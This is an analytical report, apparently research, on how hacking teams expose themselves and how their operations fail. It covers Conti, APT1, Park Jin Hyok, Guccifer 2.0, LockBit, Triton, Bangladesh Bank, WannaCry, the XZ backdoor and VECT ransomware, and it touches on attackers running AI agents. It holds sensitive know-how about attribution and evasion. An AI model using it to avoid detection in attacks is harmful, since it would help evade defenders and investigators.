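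Leaked internal files show how managers try to prevent more routine mistakes. In February 2022, after the Russian-speaking ransomware group Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone published tens of thousands of its internal chat messages. Check Point's researchers analysed them that year and found that Conti paid salaries, reviewed employees' performance and issued fines. Managers fined one employee $100 for missing a payment. A missed payment can matter to a group that rents its servers, since the hosting company may switch them off.

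Iranian managers dealt with the same risk by keeping spreadsheets. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* examines leaked spreadsheets from APT35, a group that overlaps with ITG18. Staff logged each server payment in euros and paid in small amounts of cryptocurrency through resellers in Europe. The spreadsheets kept renewals on schedule, but they made a leak more damaging because they also listed passwords, digital wallets and internet addresses. Anyone who obtained them could map the group's servers and trace its money.

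Conti kept operating for a few months after its leak. It attacked Costa Rica's government in April 2022, and the country declared a state of emergency in May. The group shut down its brand around the same time. The leak probably contributed to the shutdown, but so did Conti's declaration of support for the Russian government, which had provoked the leak, because victims became wary of paying a group that had sided with a government under sanctions. Of all these cases, Conti comes closest to a team that exposure put out of business, though its members moved to other ransomware operations.

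### Whose servers researchers find

Continued activity after an exposure doesn't always mean that a team knew about the exposure and tolerated it. The DFIR Report's *Threat Actors' Toolkit* (2024) describes an open directory that its analysts first saw on 10 December 2023. The server was still active on 11 August 2024, the day before publication, but the attackers may not have known that anyone had looked. The APT28 case is stronger evidence of tolerance because CERT-UA had publicly announced the address, although nobody outside the team knows whether the operators read the announcement.

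Open directories also overrepresent careless teams, so any error rate drawn from them would describe teams that had already made at least one serious mistake. The same bias applies to data on attackers who ran AI agents from servers they left open.

Busy teams are overrepresented too, even if they are no more careless than others. k3yp0d calls MuddyWater the most active Iranian group. If it runs ten times as many servers as a quieter team and leaves the same share of them open, researchers will find ten times as many open servers. No outsider knows how many servers each team runs, so researchers can't tell from these finds which team is more careless. The public record also depends on what security firms choose to publish. According to k3yp0d, firms published little about MuddyWater for a couple of years before March 2026 but kept reporting on it privately to customers.

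Selection bias has a different effect on the question of whether exposure stops a campaign. Teams that quit after an exposure would leave fewer later traces and might get no follow-up report, while teams that carry on give researchers more to write about. The published cases could therefore make exposure look less harmful to attackers than it is. Even so, the teams that carried on include a suspected Russian military unit and two Iranian state groups. The Russian team kept reading its victims' mail from a server whose address anyone could look up.

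## Identities exposed by reused accounts, servers and build traces

An exposed server can show which group carried out an intrusion but seldom identifies the group's members. Investigators usually get names from something an operator also used outside the operation, such as an email address, a phone number or a nickname. Indictments, sanctions notices and attribution reports often give dates for these lapses, so readers can see how much a team had achieved before anyone named its members.

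### An email address from 2004

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) traces a Chinese espionage group to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army in Shanghai and describes three of its members. The best documented of them called himself UglyGorilla. In January 2004, under the nickname Greenfield, he asked a professor on a Chinese military website whether China had "cyber troops". His profile on the site listed an email address that began with "uglygorilla". That October he registered a web domain with the same address, and the group later used the domain in its attacks. He also signed a piece of malware in 2007.

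The email address turned up again in February 2011, when the hacking collective Anonymous leaked the user list of a security forum. The list showed that the address's owner had signed up from one of the Shanghai networks his team used in its attacks. On another site, where he had uploaded a bulk-email tool in 2006, his account listed his real name as Wang Dong.

More than eight years passed between the domain registration and Mandiant's report. The registration did the group no harm in that time, and someone renewed it as late as September 2012.

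Similar lapses by the other two members revealed less about their identities. One, known as DOTA, used a Shanghai mobile number to verify an email account while Mandiant was watching, but Mandiant could not connect him to a real person. The other left a probable name and birth year, but these matched several people online.

Chinese censorship contributed to the lapses because the servers abroad that the group used for its attacks were also the easiest way for its members to reach Facebook and Twitter. In Zetter Zero Day's *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China’s PLA Hackers Came to Be*, the report's lead author, Visi Stark, recalls weather apps that sent out the hackers' location. Stark also explains that Mandiant could see so much because the group relayed its attacks through the hacked servers of small companies, and some owners agreed to leave those servers in place for Mandiant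 to monitor.

This monitoring let Mandiant calculate how often operators made exposure errors, which is rarely possible. In 1,849 of 1,905 remote logins over two years, or 97%, the operator's computer reported a Chinese keyboard setting, which the login software sends automatically. The figure may be partly circular, since a Chinese setting is one of the signs that a login belongs to the group. The domain registrations are less open to that doubt, and 24 of the 107 gave Shanghai as the owner's city. Others gave invented addresses, including one in Ohio with a Chinese phone prefix and a misspelled town.

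A team that hid its location in three registrations out of four would still have revealed it 24 times. An operator who gets most commands right can usually repeat the ones that fail, but a team cannot undo an exposure. According to Threatpost, Kris McConkey of the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers told a conference that another Chinese military group, Putter Panda, had cleaned up its domain registrations by 2014. Researchers still traced a nickname from the early registrations to an online album with photographs of the hacker and his unit's office.

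By the time Mandiant published, APT1 had stolen hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations. It kept its access for an average of 356 days in the 91 cases Mandiant could measure. In May 2014 US prosecutors indicted Wang and four other Chinese officers, none of whom is known to have stood trial.

The report disrupted the group for a while. APT1 gave up most of the servers and domains that Mandiant had published, according to CRN's *Mandiant*. Mandiant later estimated that the group was back to normal within 160 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014). Slides from FireEye (2014), the security company that had bought Mandiant, add that the technical traces Mandiant had withheld did not change. The hackers apparently replaced only what they knew was public.

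Stark remembers the aftermath differently. He believes the army largely broke up the group and moved its people and tools to other units, and that Chinese theft of business secrets never again reached the same volume. In both accounts, the hackers kept working. The accounts differ on whether exposure made them more cautious, and counting active groups would not settle that.

### The shared archive in the Park complaint

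UglyGorilla's trail was largely public, while the trail to Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, was mostly in the records of email and social media companies. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018) accuses Park of belonging to the team behind the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh Bank in 2016 and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017.

From about 2011 to 2013, Park worked in Dalian, China, for Chosun Expo, a North Korean government front company. He wrote ordinary software for paying clients and used email accounts in his own name. The hackers had a separate set of accounts, many in the false name Kim Hyon Woo. Shields connects the two sets in several steps.

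In August 2013 someone stored a password-protected archive in the online storage of a Kim Hyon Woo account. The only other account with permission to open and edit it was a Chosun Expo work email account with several links to Park, a programmer. The two accounts were also in each other's address books. The Kim Hyon Woo account was used on the same device as accounts that the team used against Sony and Bangladesh Bank, which connected the work account to the attacks.

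None of these links is conclusive by itself. Shields relies on their number and on the fact that hackers do not normally give strangers access to their working accounts. He is more cautious about who was using the accounts. He says the archive suggests that the two users were the same person or at least close associates, and he acknowledges that several people shared the accounts. Sharing therefore linked the team's members to one another but made it harder to attribute any one action to Park.

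The archive dates from 15 months before the attack on Sony and almost five years before the complaint. It was what safety engineers call a latent error, and finding it took a lot of work. Investigators gathered the evidence through about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 accounts and some 85 formal requests to foreign countries. Shields concedes that the hackers often succeeded in keeping the two sets of accounts apart.

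A complaint requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and no court has tested this one. In February 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment of Park and two other men as members of North Korean military intelligence. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, noted that week that all three were still at large. Naming Park had not stopped the team, since the thefts in the new indictment continued until August 2020, two years after he was publicly named.

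### Guccifer 2.0 and the missing VPN

In June 2016 someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed that he alone had hacked the Democratic National Committee, and he began to publish its documents. He posted through a VPN, a service that relays a user's traffic and hides its origin. Researchers at the security firm ThreatConnect could trace him only to an IP address in France that belonged to the VPN company, according to The Parallax's *For want of a VPN, Guccifer 2.0 was lost*.

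Almost two years later, Ackerman and Poulsen (2018), in *‘Lone DNC Hacker’ Guccifer 2.0 Slipped Up*, reported in the Daily Beast that he was a GRU officer who had once forgotten to switch on his VPN and left a Moscow IP address in the logs of an American social media company. The claim about the login, which the news agency UNIAN reproduced, rests on an unnamed source. Vice pointed out at the time that nobody had explained how investigators linked the IP address to a particular person.

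The story became a standard example of how one slip can expose a hacker, but it is absent from the indictment of twelve GRU officers that followed in July 2018. Prosecutors linked the persona to the officers through other evidence. On the afternoon of 15 June 2016, according to the indictment, officers used a server in Moscow to search for English phrases, several of which appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post that evening. Prosecutors also alleged that the same pool of bitcoin paid for the VPN account behind the persona's Twitter logins and for the server that hosted DCLeaks, another outlet for stolen documents.

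Prosecutors do not have to reveal every lead, so the login without a VPN may still have happened, and it may have first led investigators to the officer. But the lapses on the public record are shared payments and shared servers, which are more like the reuse in the Park complaint than like forgetting something once.

The indictment came 25 months after the persona's first post. American intelligence agencies had blamed Russia in October 2016, but by then the documents had been public for months. No one has arrested any of the twelve officers. Security firms use the name APT28 for Unit 26165, one of the two units in the indictment. If the disputed attribution of the Roundcube thefts is right, the unit was still reading Ukrainian prosecutors' email in March 2026.

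### LockBit's administrator

LockBitSupp, the head of the ransomware group LockBit, was confident enough of his anonymity to offer $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). On 7 May 2024, American, British and Australian authorities named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. The United States sanctioned him (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *United States Sanctions Senior Leader of the LockBit Ransomware Group*, 2024), and the U.S. Department of Justice charged him on 26 counts the same day.

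The authorities did not explain publicly how they had identified Khoroshev. Police had taken over LockBit's servers that February, so the evidence may have come from there. The journalist Brian Krebs later traced an email address in the sanctions listing through old domain registrations to nicknames used on criminal forums more than a decade earlier. His work makes it plausible that reused contact details exposed Khoroshev, but Krebs already had the name, which made the links much easier to find. LockBitSupp denied being Khoroshev.

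Whatever the lapse was, it exposed Khoroshev only after years of alleged attacks. CyberScoop reported that prosecutors say he had run LockBit since at least September 2019 and that attackers had used its ransomware against more than 2,500 targets in at least 120 countries. The Washington Times (2024) put the group's takings at $500 million or more and said he was not in custody and was last known to be in Russia.

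LockBit continued under the same name, but as a smaller business. It had opened a new website within a week of the February seizure, and it released a new version of its ransomware in September 2025. Britain's National Crime Agency said in May 2024 that LockBit's active affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with its software for a share of the ransom, had fallen from 194 to 69 since February. Most of that fall came before Khoroshev was publicly identified, so the loss of the servers probably explains more of it than the loss of his anonymity. The sanctions may also have hurt LockBit by making it legally risky for victims to pay, much as Conti's victims became wary after that group sided with Russia.

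### Traces from the build process

Some identifying details get into malware while its developer is building it. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, can also produce a separate file to help the developer find faults. It often records that file's full path inside the finished program. The path lists folders on the developer's own disk, so it may contain a user name or project name. It has no effect on how the program runs, and a developer who overlooks it gets no error message.

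Such paths are common enough that Steve Miller of FireEye published a survey of them in 2019, with examples from the malware of state and criminal groups in several countries. One of APT1's programs contained a path with a folder called "rouji". Mandiant explains that the word literally means "meat chicken" and is Chinese hackers' slang for an infected computer. The folder name suggests that the developer spoke Chinese but does little to identify the individual.

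A folder name was more useful in the investigation that led to Park. In March 2013 malware disabled tens of thousands of computers in South Korea. Researchers at the security firm McAfee found file paths in related programs that included a folder called "Make Troy", and named the whole series of attacks Operation Troy. The FBI later searched an email account in the name of Kim Hyon Woo and found a database sent to it in March 2011. An FBI computer scientist recovered deleted tables from it. They had columns called "TroyVersion" and "TroyPort" and contained what looked like a list of hacked computers.

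The word "Trojan" in the folder name would be weak evidence of a connection on its own, since it is a common term for malware. Shields therefore had an antivirus company check the 679 internet addresses in the database. The company recognised 46 of them from malware it had already identified, including three samples listed in McAfee's report. Investigators identified Park through the shared accounts, not through the folder name or the addresses.

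Other build traces are weaker evidence of identity. The picture that appeared on Sony's hacked computers contained time stamps in North Korea's time zone, but South Korea and Japan also use that time zone, and anybody can change a computer's clock.

### Planted traces

A developer can type any folder name or set a computer's clock to any time, so a team could leave traces that point to someone else. This happened with Olympic Destroyer, a program that disrupted the website and wireless network of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony in February 2018. Some of the early evidence pointed to North Korea.

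The most striking clue was the program's Rich header, a block of data in which Microsoft's build tools record which versions of them a developer used. It was identical to the header in a file-destroying program from the Lazarus Group, the North Korean team to which Shields assigns Park. Such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance. But researchers at the Russian security firm Kaspersky found that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The header listed Visual C++ 6.0, a tool from 1998, but the code contained features that only a much later version could have produced.

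Kaspersky published this finding in March 2018, a month after the attack. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, the other unit in the 2016 election case, over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. The forger's mistake was leaving a header that did not match the code. A forger who had built the whole program with the old tool would have been harder to catch, and nobody knows how many have done so. Three months after Kaspersky's report, Shields listed Visual C++ 6.0 among the similarities between WannaCry and other North Korean malware, but said the tool alone was not conclusive.

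False identities can also last much longer. The Insider's *Hidden Bear* describes a hacking team in another GRU unit, 29155, that broke into Qatar's largest state bank in 2016 and credited the attack to Turkish nationalists. Nobody publicly connected the GRU to the theft until The Insider obtained the team's reports and logs years later. The deception ended because of an ordinary mistake, an unprotected server, rather than because an analyst found a flaw in the cover story.

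Unit 29155 also shows how attribution can go wrong without forgery. CISA's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure* warns that the unit relies on common public tools, which makes its work easy to confuse with other groups'. In 2024, American prosecutors indicted Amin Stigal as one of the unit's hackers. He denies it, and The Insider found no digital evidence of his involvement. His father had helped found the hacking team, and The Insider thinks investigators may have mistaken the father's traces for the son's.

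Build traces are so easy to forge that the possibility of planted evidence seriously weakens them, but account histories are much harder to fake. To frame Wang Dong, someone would have had to set up the UglyGorilla email address by January 2004 and keep using it for years. Mandiant considered such a long deception and noted that the impostors could not have made "a single mistake" that revealed who they really were. In the Park case, a forger would have needed to set the permissions on an archive more than a year before the attack on Sony. The remaining doubt is mostly about individuals, because investigators can be right about a team and wrong about which of its members did what.

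### Why identification seldom meant failure

An indictment for espionage or theft usually doesn't mean the operation failed, since the team had the documents or the money long before it was identified. A better test of failure is whether the exposure came early enough, and close enough to the operators, for someone to interfere.

In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught four GRU officers who had travelled to The Hague to hack the headquarters of the world's chemical weapons watchdog. Dettmer (2018) reports in *How a Blunder Unmasked 305 Russian GRU Agents* that the men were using their real names and genuine passports. One carried a taxi receipt for a ride from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. Their laptops linked them to operations in other countries. The attempt failed, but the Dutch expelled the men instead of putting them on trial.

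The same arrests exposed a latent error from 2011, when one of the four registered his car at the address of his unit's barracks. The journalists' group Bellingcat searched a Russian traffic database for other cars at that address and found 305 more names. Alexander Gabuev of the Carnegie Moscow Center thinks officers used the address to escape traffic fines. If so, hundreds of people accepted a small risk to the unit's secrecy for personal convenience, and nothing happened for seven years.

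Dettmer also quotes the security analyst Mark Galeotti, who warns against calling the GRU incompetent. Galeotti argues that its culture puts the mission first, so disclosures of agents' names are "not blunders so much as irrelevancies". The GRU carried on after 2018, which fits his argument, although an organisation embarrassed by its mistakes might also have carried on. His argument applies better to espionage and sabotage than to work that depends on a lasting disguise.

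Hackers can bear exposure more easily when their home state protects them. Russia, China and North Korea do not hand over their intelligence officers for trial in the United States, and Russia has sheltered many criminals who avoid Russian victims. People connected with the same teams fare worse elsewhere. FDD reported that Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American who laundered money for North Korean hackers, agreed to plead guilty while Park and his two co-defendants stayed out of reach. Two LockBit affiliates arrested in Canada and the United States pleaded guilty in July 2024, and Israel extradited an alleged LockBit developer the following year. They fared worse than Khoroshev because of where they were when investigators learned their names, and an AI agent may have no equivalent of a safe country.

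The public record probably exaggerates this immunity. Prosecutors often keep charges sealed while they hope a suspect will travel, and unseal them once an arrest looks unlikely. Suspects who are out of reach are therefore overrepresented in public indictments. Teams that investigators identified early and stopped quietly may never appear in one.

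## Crashed targets and faulty malware

Hacking teams often keep working after outsiders have found their server or named their members. A fault in their own tools can do more harm because it can stop them from reaching their goal. Investigators have reconstructed a few large operations in enough detail to show what went wrong, how somebody noticed, and how much the attackers still gained.

### Triton

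In 2017 attackers broke into Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refinery, and reached its safety controllers, separate computers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), they first got in through a badly configured firewall, no later than May. Around 29 May they used stolen administrator passwords to reach an engineering workstation.

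On 2 June the attackers accidentally shut down one controller, which stopped the refinery. Engineers from Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, blamed a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after a week. The attackers kept their access for two more months and tested their programs several times. On the evening of 4 August, six controllers shut the plant down again. This time there was an investigation. The controllers run the same program on several processors and check that the copies agree, and they had gone into a safe shutdown because the copies no longer did.

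The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) alleges that a fault in the Triton malware caused both shutdowns. The department says Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, and others built Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared normal. Idaho National Laboratory instead treats the August shutdown as the moment the attackers triggered their malware. No court has tested the department's allegation, but it fits the malware's design better, since attackers who want to disable a safety system have little reason to set it off.

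The June shutdown was an error the attackers could recover from only because the engineers misread it. The August shutdown was an error that ended their campaign at this refinery. It cost the owners ten days of production and about $938,000 in revenue but caused no physical damage. If the attackers wanted to damage the plant, they failed. They came close, though, and the security firm Dragos believes that the way they targeted the six controllers could have caused major damage and deaths. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 kinds of trace that the attack could have left before August, and rates 14 of them as easy to notice.

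Prosecutors say that between February and July 2018 the same people researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them. In April 2019 FireEye reported finding the group at a second industrial site. CERT-EU (2019), the response team for the European Union's institutions, says the group had spent almost a year in that network before it reached the safety workstation.

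American government hackers may have accidentally cut much of Syria off from the internet in 2012. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told Wired in 2014 that an intelligence officer had told him the hackers disabled a central router at a Syrian internet provider while trying to install spying software on it. Snowden is the only public source for this secondhand account.

### The Bangladesh Bank transfers

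In February 2016, hackers inside Bangladesh Bank's systems sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out money from the central bank's account. They used SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Fortune (2016) reports that the Fed rejected all 35 because they lacked the names of correspondent banks, the intermediaries that receive such transfers. The hackers corrected the format and sent the orders again later that day.

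| Orders | Value | Outcome after the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about $850 million | The Fed refused them again |
| 1 | $20 million | The Fed approved it, but the money went no further than a Sri Lankan bank, and Bangladesh Bank recovered all of it |
| 4 | $81 million | The money reached accounts at a Philippine bank, and Bangladesh Bank recovered only part of it |
| 35 | about $951 million | Total attempted |

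The $20 million order became famous because the hackers misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" in the name of a Sri Lankan charity. Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked Bangladesh Bank about the spelling. The journalists' network OCCRP credited that question with blocking a further $850 million to $870 million. Bangladeshi officials gave the mistake similar credit, according to FinTech Futures' *Typo spells confusion in $101m cyber bank heist*.

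The sequence of events doesn't support that version. By Fortune's account, the Fed had already refused the other 30 orders when it approved the misspelled one, which was reversed later. According to Finextra's *Poor spelling thwarts Bangladesh Bank hackers*, the larger sum was saved because the Fed became suspicious when so many of the orders named private recipients instead of banks. The misspelling therefore saved about 2% of the money the hackers tried to take, and might have saved nothing if the Sri Lankan bank had paid out at once.

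The hackers' most expensive error was a planning error, their choice of recipients. It cost them far more than the missing bank names, which they fixed within hours, or the misspelling, which lost them one payment. Counting both attempts, four of 70 orders (6%) delivered money. The hackers got away with about 8.5% of the amount they had requested, or $81 million before recoveries. An assessor would call the operation a success if the goal was to steal a large sum, but not if it was to empty the account.

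### WannaCry's kill switch and payment system

In May 2017 the ransomware program WannaCry spread by itself between Windows computers around the world, using an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The FBI blames the same North Korean team that robbed Bangladesh Bank. WannaCry had two well-known faults, one in how it decided whether to run and the other in how it collected money.

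Before doing any damage, the WannaCry program tried to contact an unregistered web domain, and it quit if it got a reply. A researcher known as MalwareTech registered the domain while studying the program, and new infections no longer encrypted files or spread. Connections to the domain give an idea of how much the attackers lost. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) counted roughly 727,000 internet addresses that connected over about two weeks and probably belonged to victims. Many of these addresses were apparently each shared by several computers.

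The attackers never explained the check. Sophos, a security firm, says they may have wanted a way to stop the attack but were more likely trying to avoid analysis. Researchers run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request with a fake reply. A reply from an unregistered domain would therefore indicate a sandbox. MalwareTech came to the same view, according to eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains*. If Sophos and MalwareTech are right, the check worked as written, and the mistake was to let it depend on a domain that anyone could register.

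The second fault was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Symantec found that it stopped WannaCry from giving each victim a separate Bitcoin address, SecurityWeek reported. All the payments went to three shared addresses, so the attackers could not match them to victims. By the time of the report, victims had made more than 260 payments, worth about $78,000.

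Researchers at McAfee also concluded that the attackers could not tell who had paid. CircleID (2017) reported that the researchers found this puzzling because WannaCry spread so effectively and managed its encryption keys reasonably well. ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* cites reports that some victims got their files back just by telling the attackers they had paid. Those reports suggest that the attackers were improvising around the bug. The attackers may also have lost payments from victims who heard that paying was unlikely to help.

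Another interpretation is that the attackers neither expected nor prepared for so many victims. Researchers at Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, inferred this from the shared addresses, according to International Business Times UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'*. Symantec's finding weakens this argument, because the code was supposed to create an address for each victim. The attackers had therefore planned for separate payments but failed to test the plan properly.

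WannaCry made only $78,000, about a thousandth of what the same team had taken from Bangladesh Bank. If the aim was disruption, the attack succeeded until MalwareTech registered its kill-switch domain.

### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing ordinary work on it and gained the authority to publish new releases. The releases of late February and 9 March 2024 contained a backdoor, hidden code that could give an outsider access to a computer through the remote-login program SSH. Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files disguised as test data, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). One essential part was only in the packaged releases, so programmers who read the project's public code would have seen nothing wrong.

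The xz backdoor used too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Andres Freund (2024) describes noticing that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time on his test systems. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory faults in programs. He saw these symptoms over some weeks before he worked out the cause, and at first he suspected only Debian, the version of Linux he was using. He published his findings on 29 March, less than three weeks after the second malicious release.

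Jia Tan's attempt to repair the errors left more evidence, because it involved new code and public messages about supposed fixes. In a passage that Ivan Delalande (2024) quoted in a reply the same day, Freund pointed to several weeks of such activity and concluded that Jia Tan was either directly involved or, less likely, the victim of a severe compromise.

The attackers behind the XZ Utils backdoor achieved almost none of what it could have given them. The affected systems were mostly very new or continuously updated versions of Linux, Linux Compatible noted, while many organisations run their servers on older, stable versions. Nobody has publicly identified a victim. The slow logins that the backdoor caused ended the campaign, but they would have been a trivial error if no one had investigated them. Freund was not looking for a backdoor, and a more efficient one might have reached the stable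 versions. Nobody knows how often that has happened, because researchers have no reason to look for a backdoor that causes no symptoms.

### Ransomware that cannot restore files

VECT is a ransomware service that first appeared on a Russian-language crime forum in December 2025. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) explains why neither the service's developers nor its affiliates can fully restore most files the program encrypts. The researchers obtained the program through an account on BreachForums, another crime forum, whose members had all been offered access.

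To decrypt data that VECT has encrypted, an attacker needs a secret key and a nonce, a random number that the program generates for each piece of data. The program encrypts a file of up to 128 KB in one piece and saves the nonce at the end of the file. In a larger file, it encrypts four pieces of up to 32 KB each, which begin at the start, a quarter of the way through, halfway and three-quarters of the way through. It generates a new nonce for each piece but stores it in the same place in memory, overwriting the previous one. It then saves only the fourth nonce, so nobody, including the attackers, can decrypt the first three pieces.

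Check Point Research calls VECT a wiper and writes that the first three quarters of every large file are unrecoverable. Its description of the file format implies a smaller loss, because VECT encrypts only four 32 KB pieces of each large file, and only the first three are unrecoverable. Those three pieces make up three quarters of a 128 KB file but less than 0.01% of a 1 GB database. A database without its first 32 KB may not open, but a specialist might be able to salvage much of the rest.

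The developers could easily have missed the fault, because the program reports no error and files of up to 128 KB decrypt correctly. The ransom note offers to decrypt up to four small files as proof. Check Point Research found the same fault in a version older than VECT 2.0, and nobody had corrected it by 28 April 2026. Other parts of the program were careless too. Affiliates could choose between three encryption speeds, but the choice had no effect. The program also spares computers in Ukraine, which most such services stopped doing in 2022. Check Point Research suspects that an AI model wrote that code or that the developers reused an old program.

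At that time VECT's website listed only two victims. The group can still collect money despite the fault, because a victim may pay before learning of it and the ransom note also threatens to publish stolen data. But once victims know about the fault, they no longer have the main reason to pay for decryption.

Another ransomware group, Nitrogen, made a different mistake with the same result. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) reports that the group's malware, based on leaked Conti code, has a version for ESXi, VMware's software for running virtual machines, that encrypts every file with the wrong public key. Data locked with a public key can only be unlocked with the matching private key. The attackers' private key doesn't match, so victims without usable backups cannot recover their servers even if they pay.

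### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that covert cyber operations inherently tend to disappoint because hackers have to work through systems that other people designed and own. They must find a weakness, exploit it without being noticed, gain control of the system and keep it until they have produced the effect they want.

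These tasks limit speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Intensity combines how severely the operation affects each target (scope) with how many targets it affects (scale). Control is the attackers' hold over the system and over the effects they produce through it. Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, a gain in one tends to reduce the other two, and a gain in two reduces the third doubly. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Attackers who reach more systems give more people a chance to discover them. Careful control takes time and usually means fewer targets.

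He tests the argument on five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to Russia, four of them to a GRU team called Sandworm.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | about 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | Staff restored power by hand within 6 hours |
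| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Power cut of 75 minutes | The most destructive function failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected | Sandworm limited the spread by design |

The 2016 attack failed in much the same way as Triton. Sandworm's program could in theory have caused lasting damage by switching off the relays that protect electrical equipment. But the attackers had not allowed for the devices' communication protocol reversing the order of network addresses, so their commands went out with the wrong addresses and the devices did not recognize them. The 2015 attack was helped by the inaction of the power companies, which had all discovered the intrusion months before the blackout.

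NotPetya did the most damage, about 0.5% of Ukraine's annual output by the estimate Maschmeyer uses. He attributes its reach to a loss of control, which also brought American sanctions against Russia. BadRabbit, by contrast, installed only when a person clicked on a fake software update. Because the same team built both, using largely the same code, they are his best evidence that it is hard to increase an attack's scale without losing control of it.

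Maschmeyer's evidence about speed is weaker. The 31 months before the 2016 attack include the 19 months before the 2015 attack, so Sandworm needed only 12 more to prepare the more ambitious operation. He also estimates that work on BadRabbit began around September 2016, three months before work on NotPetya. Any improvement that Sandworm made in response to NotPetya must have taken less than four months, the time between the two attacks. Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of the five cases tests his prediction about increasing only speed.

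Slowness can also come from how a team is organised. An article in War on the Rocks applies the trilemma to US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force. It argues that the command's operations take weeks or months because it inherited its structure from a patient intelligence agency, and that the technology doesn't require such delays. If so, a better-organised team might gain speed without giving up control.

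In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, accepts the trade-offs but thinks they apply to almost all malicious hacking, including theft. He wants to add secrecy as a fourth variable. He also argues that attacks which reach thousands of victims through one action can be more useful than Maschmeyer allows, and that Maschmeyer shouldn't have dismissed ransomware in a footnote. Maschmeyer's reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), agrees that the trilemma extends to malicious hacking in general. But he treats secrecy as a precondition that causes the other trade-offs, and he maintains that large effects have little value if attackers cannot direct them. He leaves out espionage because it collects information without disrupting the target, so the long thefts by APT1 and APT28 don't contradict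 his argument.

Maschmeyer and Healey also disagree about AI. In the 2021 article, Maschmeyer expected it to help attackers map networks and control large operations, but also to help defenders detect them. Healey answered that new technology has often favoured attackers and that only a few defenders could afford AI-based defences.

Triton fits the trilemma well. The attackers aimed for a severe effect on equipment they did not fully understand, and they lost control of it twice. Their year of preparation at the second site would also fit if they slowed down to avoid another accident, but nobody outside the team knows why they took so long.

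The XZ operation fits Maschmeyer's argument less well. He warns that slow operations are likely to be discovered prematurely, but nobody noticed the slow part of this one. Its problems began within weeks of the first malicious release, when the code started running on other people's computers. This supports his point about scale more than his point about time.

The trilemma explains the largest loss in the Bangladesh Bank case, because the thieves tried to take almost everything in one day and the number of unusual orders drew attention. It doesn't explain the misspelling "fandation", which could have appeared in a single small order. WannaCry's payment bug would have caused the same confusion in an attack on a few dozen companies, although WannaCry looks like a typical case of scale without control. Losing the nonces gave VECT's developers no extra speed or reach.

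The trilemma therefore best explains faults that occur when attackers target a system they cannot fully rehearse on. VECT's developers could have found their mistake by decrypting one large file on their own computer, while the Triton team would have needed controllers set up like the refinery's. Even for faults like Triton's, a fair test of the trilemma would also have to include ambitious operations that succeeded and stayed secret.

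## Experiments with professional penetration testers

Experiments with penetration testers include participants who make no progress, whereas most records of real intrusions leave such attackers out. The main experiments were designed to test whether defenders can slow attackers down by deceiving them, and they measured failure rates only incidentally. The groups that faced no deception come closest to a baseline.

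### The Tularosa Study

The Tularosa Study grew out of pilot tests at the US National Security Agency, which Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade described in *Friend or Faux* (2017). Ferguson-Walter's later review, *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022), reports that an established team of three testers attacked a live research network in four sessions, about six months apart. In the first session they didn't know that 19% of the machines were decoys, imitation computers that answer scans but can't be broken into. The testers targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable and launched 83% of their exploits at decoys.

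The full experiment took place mostly in 2017, with 139 professionals. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the first day's work of 123 of them. Each participant worked alone on an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. The organisers added 50 decoys for about half of the participants. They also warned about half, some with decoys and some without, that the network might contain deception. They told participants to act as a skilled hacking group that already had a foothold and wanted to learn as much as possible without spoiling later operations.

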